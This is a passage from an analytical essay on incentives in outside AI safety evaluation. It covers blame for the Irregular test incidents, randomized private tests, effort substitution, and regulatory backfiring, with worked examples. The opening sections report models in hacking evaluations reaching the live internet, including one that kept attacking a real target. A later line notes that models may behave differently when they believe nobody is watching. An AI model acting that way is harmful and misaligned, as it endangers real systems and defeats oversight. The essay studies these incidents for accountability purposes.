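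Irregular accepted much of the blame. It attributed the choice of name to "human oversight" and said it had left internet access on by mistake. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also cites time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. But the company promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that the error wasn't entirely its own.

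Anthropic also described a misunderstanding with Irregular. It said neither had known about the open connection, and both could have checked the network beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a brief summary that mentioned only a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

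#### Whether an outsider can divide the blame

The answer depends partly on what the parties had agreed. If Irregular promised to isolate the machines and didn't, it bears most of the blame for the open connection. If the two sides never settled whether a test would run online, the developer shares the blame. Anthropic told Claude in its own prompt that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. The agreed specifications would help to settle this, but none of the companies has published them.

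The companies also disagree about how many tests went wrong. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the matching name explains only one of its incidents, and the open connection is the more important failure.

Irregular's account makes it hard to check any of this. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name. It says that its staff made a mistake, that the domain was obscure, and that people can register new domains after a test is designed. The first would be a failure of process, the second an unavoidable limitation, and the third an accident of timing, but Irregular doesn't specify which one applied.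 It also doesn't give the total number of incidents. Earlier, Irregular had declined to tell Martin whether the same flaw had affected other clients, as Martin reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

UK AISI has shown that better disclosure is possible. When models went beyond their instructions in its own tests in July, it published how many incidents there were, what happened, which models were involved and when it detected the incidents. OpenAI reports that UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access but hadn't told the models how they could use it, and that the institute named this as a possible cause. An outsider can therefore tell which decisions were UK AISI's.

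Comparing several developers helps a little in working out who was responsible for the Irregular incidents. Four developers had similar failures with the same evaluator, which suggests that the evaluator was at fault. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore treats the incidents as largely one problem at one supplier. But the developers apparently missed the problem for two months or more, so a lapse they shared could also explain the pattern.

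The developers could probably have caught the problem. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 500 transcripts at random would have had only a 2% chance of seeing one. But either side could have searched the transcripts for internet connections, or checked the connection before the tests began.

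Comparing the models provides some evidence about the developers' training. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while Anthropic's newer research model stopped, though Anthropic warns that its incidents were not a controlled comparison. Google says that Gemini stopped too, but outsiders have only Google's account of this.

The public record therefore suggests that both sides were careless, but it doesn't show exactly how much each was to blame. It is also unclear who was responsible for the rush. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If the developers set Irregular's deadlines, they helped cause the errors that Lahav attributes to time pressure.

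Each company also has reasons to shape its account. A developer would rather have the press report a supplier's mistake than its own, and an evaluator that depends on a few large customers may prefer taking the blame to arguing with them. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to continuing to work with Irregular, so it doesn't seem to have lost either customer because of the public blame.

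A court could demand the contracts, configuration records and messages, and could probably divide the blame much better with them. If the penalty charges each party for the whole harm, the court doesn't need to divide the blame. It needs only the size of the harm and proof that both parties contributed to the work. This is an important advantage over a negligence rule, but such penalties still fail when the parties can't pay.

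### Paying for what can be measured

Even an informative result usually reflects only part of the work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, some of which their employer can't measure well. They showed that when the tasks compete for a worker's attention, paying for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, so the best contract may pay no bonus at all.

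Suppose an evaluator has ten days to divide between running standard attacks and searching for new kinds of flaw, and the developer can count only the standard attacks. Let the evaluation's value be x(10 − x), where *x* is the number of days spent on standard attacks, so that each kind of work is useless without the other. The evaluator cares about safety, and each unit of this value is worth $1,000 to it. If it is paid a flat fee, it spends five days on each task, and the evaluation's value is 25.

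Now the developer adds a bonus of $4,000 for each day of standard attacks. The evaluator maximises

1,000x(10 − x) + 4,000x,

so it chooses x = 7. The developer can count more work than before, but the value falls to 21. A bonus of $10,000 a day leads the evaluator to spend all ten days on standard attacks, and the value falls to zero.

This is a strong argument for flat pay when evaluators would do useful work anyway. It is weaker when they wouldn't, because a bonus for part of the job may be better than no work. A bonus could also persuade the evaluator to work more than ten days, which the example rules out. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could pay one team for each standard attack and pay another a flat fee to look for new flaws.

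### Random tests

Developers face the same temptation when customers and regulators judge a model by its scores on published tests. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, proposes that evaluators keep their tests private and choose among them at random.

Truong and colleagues model an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public and a developer who may know others. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains its AI model for that list. They prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for the public unless the evaluator knows every task that matters. In their alternative, the evaluator scores the AI model on one task picked at random from a private set. The developer doesn't know which tasks are in the set, so it has to prepare for every task it thinks might be included.

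For example, suppose four dangers matter equally and the evaluator can test for only two of them. A developer that knows which two has no reason to work on the others, but one that thinks all four are equally likely to be tested has reason to work on them all. The evaluator gets this extra effort only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

The scheme therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. Let μ be the weight that the public gives to each task and π the probability that the developer gives to each task coming up. The loss to the public is then at most

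4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can't exceed B in any case, so this guarantee is useful only when the distance is below a quarter. For the developer that knows which two dangers the evaluator can test, the distance is a half, so the formula guarantees nothing. A danger that neither side has thought of also gets no deliberate attention.

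Secrecy becomes less effective as the evaluator repeats the tests. If the evaluator uses *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. With N = 400 and k = 8, this fraction is one sixth after ten rounds and one half after fifty. The evaluator can reveal less by using fewer tasks, but halving the number roughly doubles the variance of the score.

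Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep looking for gaps in their tests, for instance by studying incident reports from users, and add tasks to fill those gaps. They simulated this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and an evaluator whose tasks covered only four of eight skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing as the developer learned what to expect, but with them it rose at first and then fell.

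These conditions are hard to meet because nobody can reliably measure what a developer believes, and finding good new tests is slow. HELM, a well-known collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 in five years. Test results are also less reliable when models can detect that they are being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

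The model also assumes an evaluator that acts in the public interest, so it addresses the developer's effort and leaves the evaluator's aside.

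## Whether outside testing adds to the developer's own work or replaces it

A developer may respond to outside testing by doing more or less of its own, depending largely on how the two parties' efforts combine. Their efforts are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. In the running example, Y = 8d + 4e, they are neither, because each unit of the developer's effort adds 8 to Y however much the evaluator does.

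### When either party can catch the flaw

Two searches for the same flaws are substitutes. If an evaluator catches 60% of flaws, it would catch 60% of those the developer could find, so the developer's own search is worth only 40% of what it would be without the evaluator.

Suppose a flaw that both the developer and an outside evaluator miss costs the developer 100, and a search that finds the flaw with probability *p* costs the developer 100p². A developer working alone chooses p = 50%, where a slightly better search would cost as much as it saved. If an evaluator independently catches a fraction *q* of flaws, the developer reduces *p* to (1 − q)/2.

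| Evaluator catches | Developer catches | Flaws that escape both | Escapes if the developer had not cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 20%, but the developer expects 60% | 20% | 64% | 40% |

A superficial evaluation adds almost nothing here. An evaluator that catches a fifth of flaws reduces escapes only from 50% to 48%, because the developer cuts its own effort by nearly enough to cancel the evaluator's contribution. In the last row, a developer that overestimates its evaluator lets more flaws through than it would with no evaluator. This mistake seems easy to make, since developers can't see how hard evaluators search, and a report that finds no flaws wouldn't correct the overestimate.

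A developer that bears the whole harm from escaped flaws can be right to cut back its own search. When the evaluator catches 60% of flaws, cutting back saves the developer 21 on search, and it expects to lose only an extra 12 from escaped flaws. If the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, it catches 12.5% of flaws without an evaluator and 5% with one, while the best rate for society would be 20% even with the evaluator's help. The main problem in that case is that the developer was already doing too little without the evaluator.

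The developer and the evaluator can avoid displacement by looking for different things. The developer could test how the model behaves in ordinary use, while the evaluator tests for rare and dangerous abilities that only specialists are likely to find. A thorough evaluator then doesn't make the developer's search less valuable. But each area gets only one search, so nobody catches what a careless searcher misses. For the most dangerous flaws, some overlap is probably worth the extra effort.

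### When a finding needs a repair

Finding flaws and repairing them are complements. If an evaluator finds 60% of flaws and the developer properly repairs half of those, the evaluation removes 30% of flaws. Raising the evaluator's rate to 80% would remove another 10%, or another 20% if the developer properly repaired every flaw found. A good repair team is also worth more when the evaluator finds more flaws. The same evaluator can therefore lead a developer to search less and repair more.

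In the extreme case, neither party's work has any value without the other's. Let

Y = 12 × the smaller of *d* and *e*,

where *d* is now the developer's effort on repairs, *e* is the evaluator's effort on searching, and the costs are still d²/2 and e²/2. The two should do equal amounts, since any excess is wasted. First-best effort is d = e = 6, which gives Y = 72, costs of 36 and a net value of 36.

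An equal split of Y supports this. If the evaluator chooses 6, each unit of the developer's effort up to 6 earns it 6 and costs it at most 6, and anything beyond 6 earns nothing. The evaluator faces the same choice. In the additive example, an equal split produced only half the efficient effort. It does better here because a party that slacks also wastes its partner's work. Each unit of effort it withholds lowers Y by 12, and its half of that loss is enough to deter it.

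Unfortunately, an equal split also allows equilibria with less effort. If the evaluator chooses 2, the developer's best choice is also 2, because it would have nothing more to repair. Every pair of equal efforts from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium. The net value is 20 when both choose 2 and zero when both choose 0. A developer that expects a cursory report has little reason to keep a repair team ready, and an evaluator has little reason to search if it expects the developer to ignore its report.

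A minimum standard for one party can raise the effort of both. If a rule requires the evaluator to choose an effort level of at least 4, the developer will match it, so neither side will settle below 4. The rule would need to cover effort that someone can verify, such as days of testing, and it works only if those days produce findings. A developer could get a similar effect by committing repair staff before the evaluation starts.

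鵜野, who extends the economist Vislie's two-partner model to any number of partners, is optimistic about complementary work. He compares a firm that relies on such work to a community whose members keep its customs without enforcement. The comparison fits the equilibrium at 6, but a community can also keep bad customs.

The 80/20 split that was best in the additive example does badly when the work is complementary. The evaluator earns only 2.4 per unit and stops after 2.4 units of work, the developer does the same amount, and the net value falls to 23. A flat fee is riskier still, because the net value falls to zero if the evaluator does nothing, whereas in the additive example it fell only slightly. The more a developer's work depends on outside findings, the more important it is that evaluators paid a flat fee care about safety or fear for their reputations.

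### When dividing the output can work

The complementary example doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the proof that Border completes assumes that more effort from either party always raises output and that output changes smoothly with effort. In the example, output depends on the smaller of the two efforts, which violates both assumptions.

Legros and Matthews (1993) give a necessary and sufficient condition for partners to reach full efficiency while dividing exactly what they produce. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, had already worked out a version of it. He considers each output that could result if one partner departed from the efficient plan. There are two ways for the partners to deter that departure:

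- The output clears at least one partner, who could not have caused it alone. The contract can then take money from the suspects and give it to that partner.
- Every partner could have caused it, but the lost output is at least as large as the effort costs that all of them could have saved by causing it, added together. The loss is then large enough to punish everyone.

In the additive example, the two parties' savings from causing a loss of 1 add up to 1.96. This is more than the loss, so no division of the output can deter both. In the complementary example, each party would save just under 0.5 by causing a loss of 1. These savings add up to 0.99, so the loss is just large enough for some division to deter both.

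Clearing one partner of blame may be the more useful idea in practice. Suppose an evaluator gives the developer a dated list of flaws, and one of them later causes harm. The evaluator evidently found that flaw, so the failure lies in the repair or in the decision to release. If the harm comes from a flaw that isn't on the list, either or both parties could be at fault. Some failures are therefore much easier to attribute when one party looks for flaws, the other repairs them, and there is a written record of what passed between them. This advantage disappears if the evaluator also helps with the repair.

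Legros and Matthews also find that partnerships can typically reach full efficiency when each partner has a limited number of possible actions, because different lapses will rarely produce exactly the same output. This result is less useful when luck also affects output, because small differences become harder to detect. *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, reviews conditions under which efficient or nearly efficient contracts are still possible when outcomes are uncertain. None of these conditions covers a well-known example with two partners and only two possible results, high or low output, just as there are only two results when the outcome is either an accident or no accident.

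#### Getting close to efficiency

Even where full efficiency is impossible, Legros and Matthews show that many partnerships can get close to it if one partner occasionally slacks on purpose. In the additive example, the evaluator always chooses e = 4. The developer chooses d = 8 for 99 releases out of 100 and d = 0 for the other, without telling the evaluator which. The developer's pay is calculated by assuming that the evaluator did its full share and finding how much effort by the developer would explain the result. The developer receives the cost of that effort, up to 32, plus 16. It therefore earns 16 after costs whether or not it works, and has no reason to depart from the plan. The evaluator gets the rest, which is 32 in a normal release.

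When the developer does nothing, Y is 16 if the evaluator did its job and lower if it didn't. The developer alone can't bring Y below 16, so any lower result means the evaluator didn't do its job. Under the contract, the evaluator then pays the developer a fine of 650. A 1% chance of this fine is enough to keep the evaluator working, and the average net value is 39.7 out of a possible 40.

This scheme is clever but would be a terrible way to run AI safety, because the developer would have to skip all its safety work on one release in a hundred and the evaluator would have to be able to pay about twenty times its usual income. If the evaluator could pay only 66, the developer would have to skip its work on one release in ten. Legros and Matthews note that how close the partners can get to efficiency depends on how much liability they can bear.

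A simple split can also fail when the work is complementary. *Efficiency in complementary partnerships with competition* (Sand, 2005) studies a market with strictly complementary inputs and finds that simple linear sharing can't produce the socially optimal effort, but a modified linear rule can.

### A general developer and a specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product in sequence. A generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A regulator first announces minimum levels of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Either company can abandon the project, and then both earn nothing.

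In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. The table shows the results for an equal split of revenue. The specialist's minimum applies to the finished product.

| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
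| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe than no minimum. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the generalist reaches, so a generalist that did nothing would share the revenue from a product with safety of only 0.25. With the minimum, if the generalist does nothing, the specialist has to bring the product to 0.40 by itself or give up. It still earns a small profit, so it complies. The generalist earns 0.20 for doing nothing, compared with 0.1875 when it did its share, so it stops working on safety.

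Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum has this effect. The harmful range of minimums lies just below the level of safety the companies would have chosen without a minimum, and it is wider when the generalist gets more of the revenue. With an equal split, it runs from 0.375 to 0.5. The effect also appears when the companies bargain over the split after learning the minimum.

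Minimums for both companies work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both companies would have liked to promise this much effort, but the specialist would have gained by breaking its promise once the generalist had done its part. Regulation holds them to the promise, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that it is a mistake to ask which single company can best prevent harm, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

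#### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion about a similar supply chain, in which one provider serves several competing firms. The provider invests in safety first, then negotiates its fees, and the firms decide how much safety work to add. Each firm does less safety work as the provider does more, but the total never falls. Setting a minimum for the firms' safety work raises safety if the minimum is strong and has no effect if it is weak.

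Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that Tsoy's firms aim for a target level of safety. A firm that wants 100 units adds 70 if the provider supplies 30, and 40 if the provider supplies 60. Because the firm would fill any gap up to 100, a legal minimum of 80 gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. Laufer's specialist adds a fixed amount, so it fills the gap the generalist leaves only when a legal minimum forces it to.

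In Tsoy's model, the provider's safety work fully replaces the downstream firms' own work up to the target, so a rule that makes the provider supply 60 instead of 30 only moves work from the firms to the provider. This may still save money, because the provider does the work once for all its customers, but it doesn't make the products safer. A regulator would want to know whether downstream firms aim for a target or add a fixed amount. Neither paper tests this with data from real companies. Both assume that the regulator can enforce its minimums, which is harder when effort is hidden.

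### When the second party only reports flaws

An evaluator can't bring an unsafe model up to standard, so a developer can't leave repairs to the evaluator as Laufer's generalist leaves work to the specialist. The developer can still rely on the evaluator to find problems, though. A rule that requires thorough evaluation but lets the developer ignore the report could therefore reduce the developer's own search without ensuring more repairs. A rule that forbids release until the model passes works more like a minimum standard for the developer, provided the test is good.

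The evaluator's report can also cost the developer something. A reported flaw might delay a launch or embarrass the company, which it could have avoided by finding the flaw first. Let *E* be the cost of a reported flaw. In the earlier example, where an escaped flaw costs the developer 100, a flaw that the developer fails to catch now costs it an average of

100(1 − q) + Eq.

A better evaluator still makes the developer search less if E is below 100, but makes it search more if E is above 100. When E is 150 and the evaluator catches 60% of flaws, the developer catches 65%, compared with 50% working alone. Outside testing therefore adds to the developer's own search only if a reported flaw is worse for the developer than an escaped one.

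This condition is easier to meet when the developer bears little of the harm. If the developer loses only 25 from an escaped flaw, it has to lose only slightly more than 25 from a report. The developer loses almost nothing from a confidential report to its own researchers, so such a report is more likely than one the evaluator can publish to replace internal testing. But a developer that would lose a lot from reports also has more reason to choose a lenient evaluator or refuse access.

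The pollution audits in Gujarat fit this account, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those with the most to lose from a truthful report. But the experiment concerned pollution control rather than testing, and no plant could have expected an auditor to reduce its pollution for it.

Financial auditing is closer to the case where either party can catch the problem. A company's internal controls, such as requiring two people to approve each payment, are meant to prevent or catch many of the errors that an auditor looks for. Suppose greater liability leads an auditor to catch 60% of errors instead of 20%. With the numbers in the first table, the company's controls then catch 20% instead of 40%, and the share of errors that both miss falls from 48% to 32%. If the law also moves half of the company's liability to the auditor, the company catches only 10%, and the share that both miss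 rises to 36%. Making auditors or evaluators liable is therefore safer when it adds to the liability of the company they examine than when it replaces it.

### Fixes that followed outside findings

AI developers have made repairs in response to outside findings, as in the government institutes' tests that Brundage and colleagues cite. These cases show that outside work can be useful, but not how much it adds to the developer's own. In March, METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had missed, but the company might have found them itself a month later. A developer might also have left an area untested because it knew an evaluator was coming, so that the evaluator found a flaw the developer would otherwise have caught. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, since a developer would rather announce a repair than a warning it ignored.

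The tests run by Irregular are rare evidence of what developers do without prompting. Anthropic found its three break-ins within about a day of looking, but it looked only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A plausible reason it didn't look earlier is that it relied on Irregular to keep the tests isolated. If so, hiring Irregular replaced some of Anthropic's own checking until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check for itself.

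A developer could measure this better with an experiment. Before its next release, it could list the dangers it plans to test for, choose half of them at random for outside evaluation, and tell its staff which ones. It could then compare how many hours staff spent on each half, and how many flaws they found, before the evaluator arrived. If staff did less work on the half assigned to outsiders, that would suggest that outside testing replaces internal testing. Staff might move their time to the other half, which would exaggerate the difference, so the developer would also need to compare their total hours with those for earlier releases.
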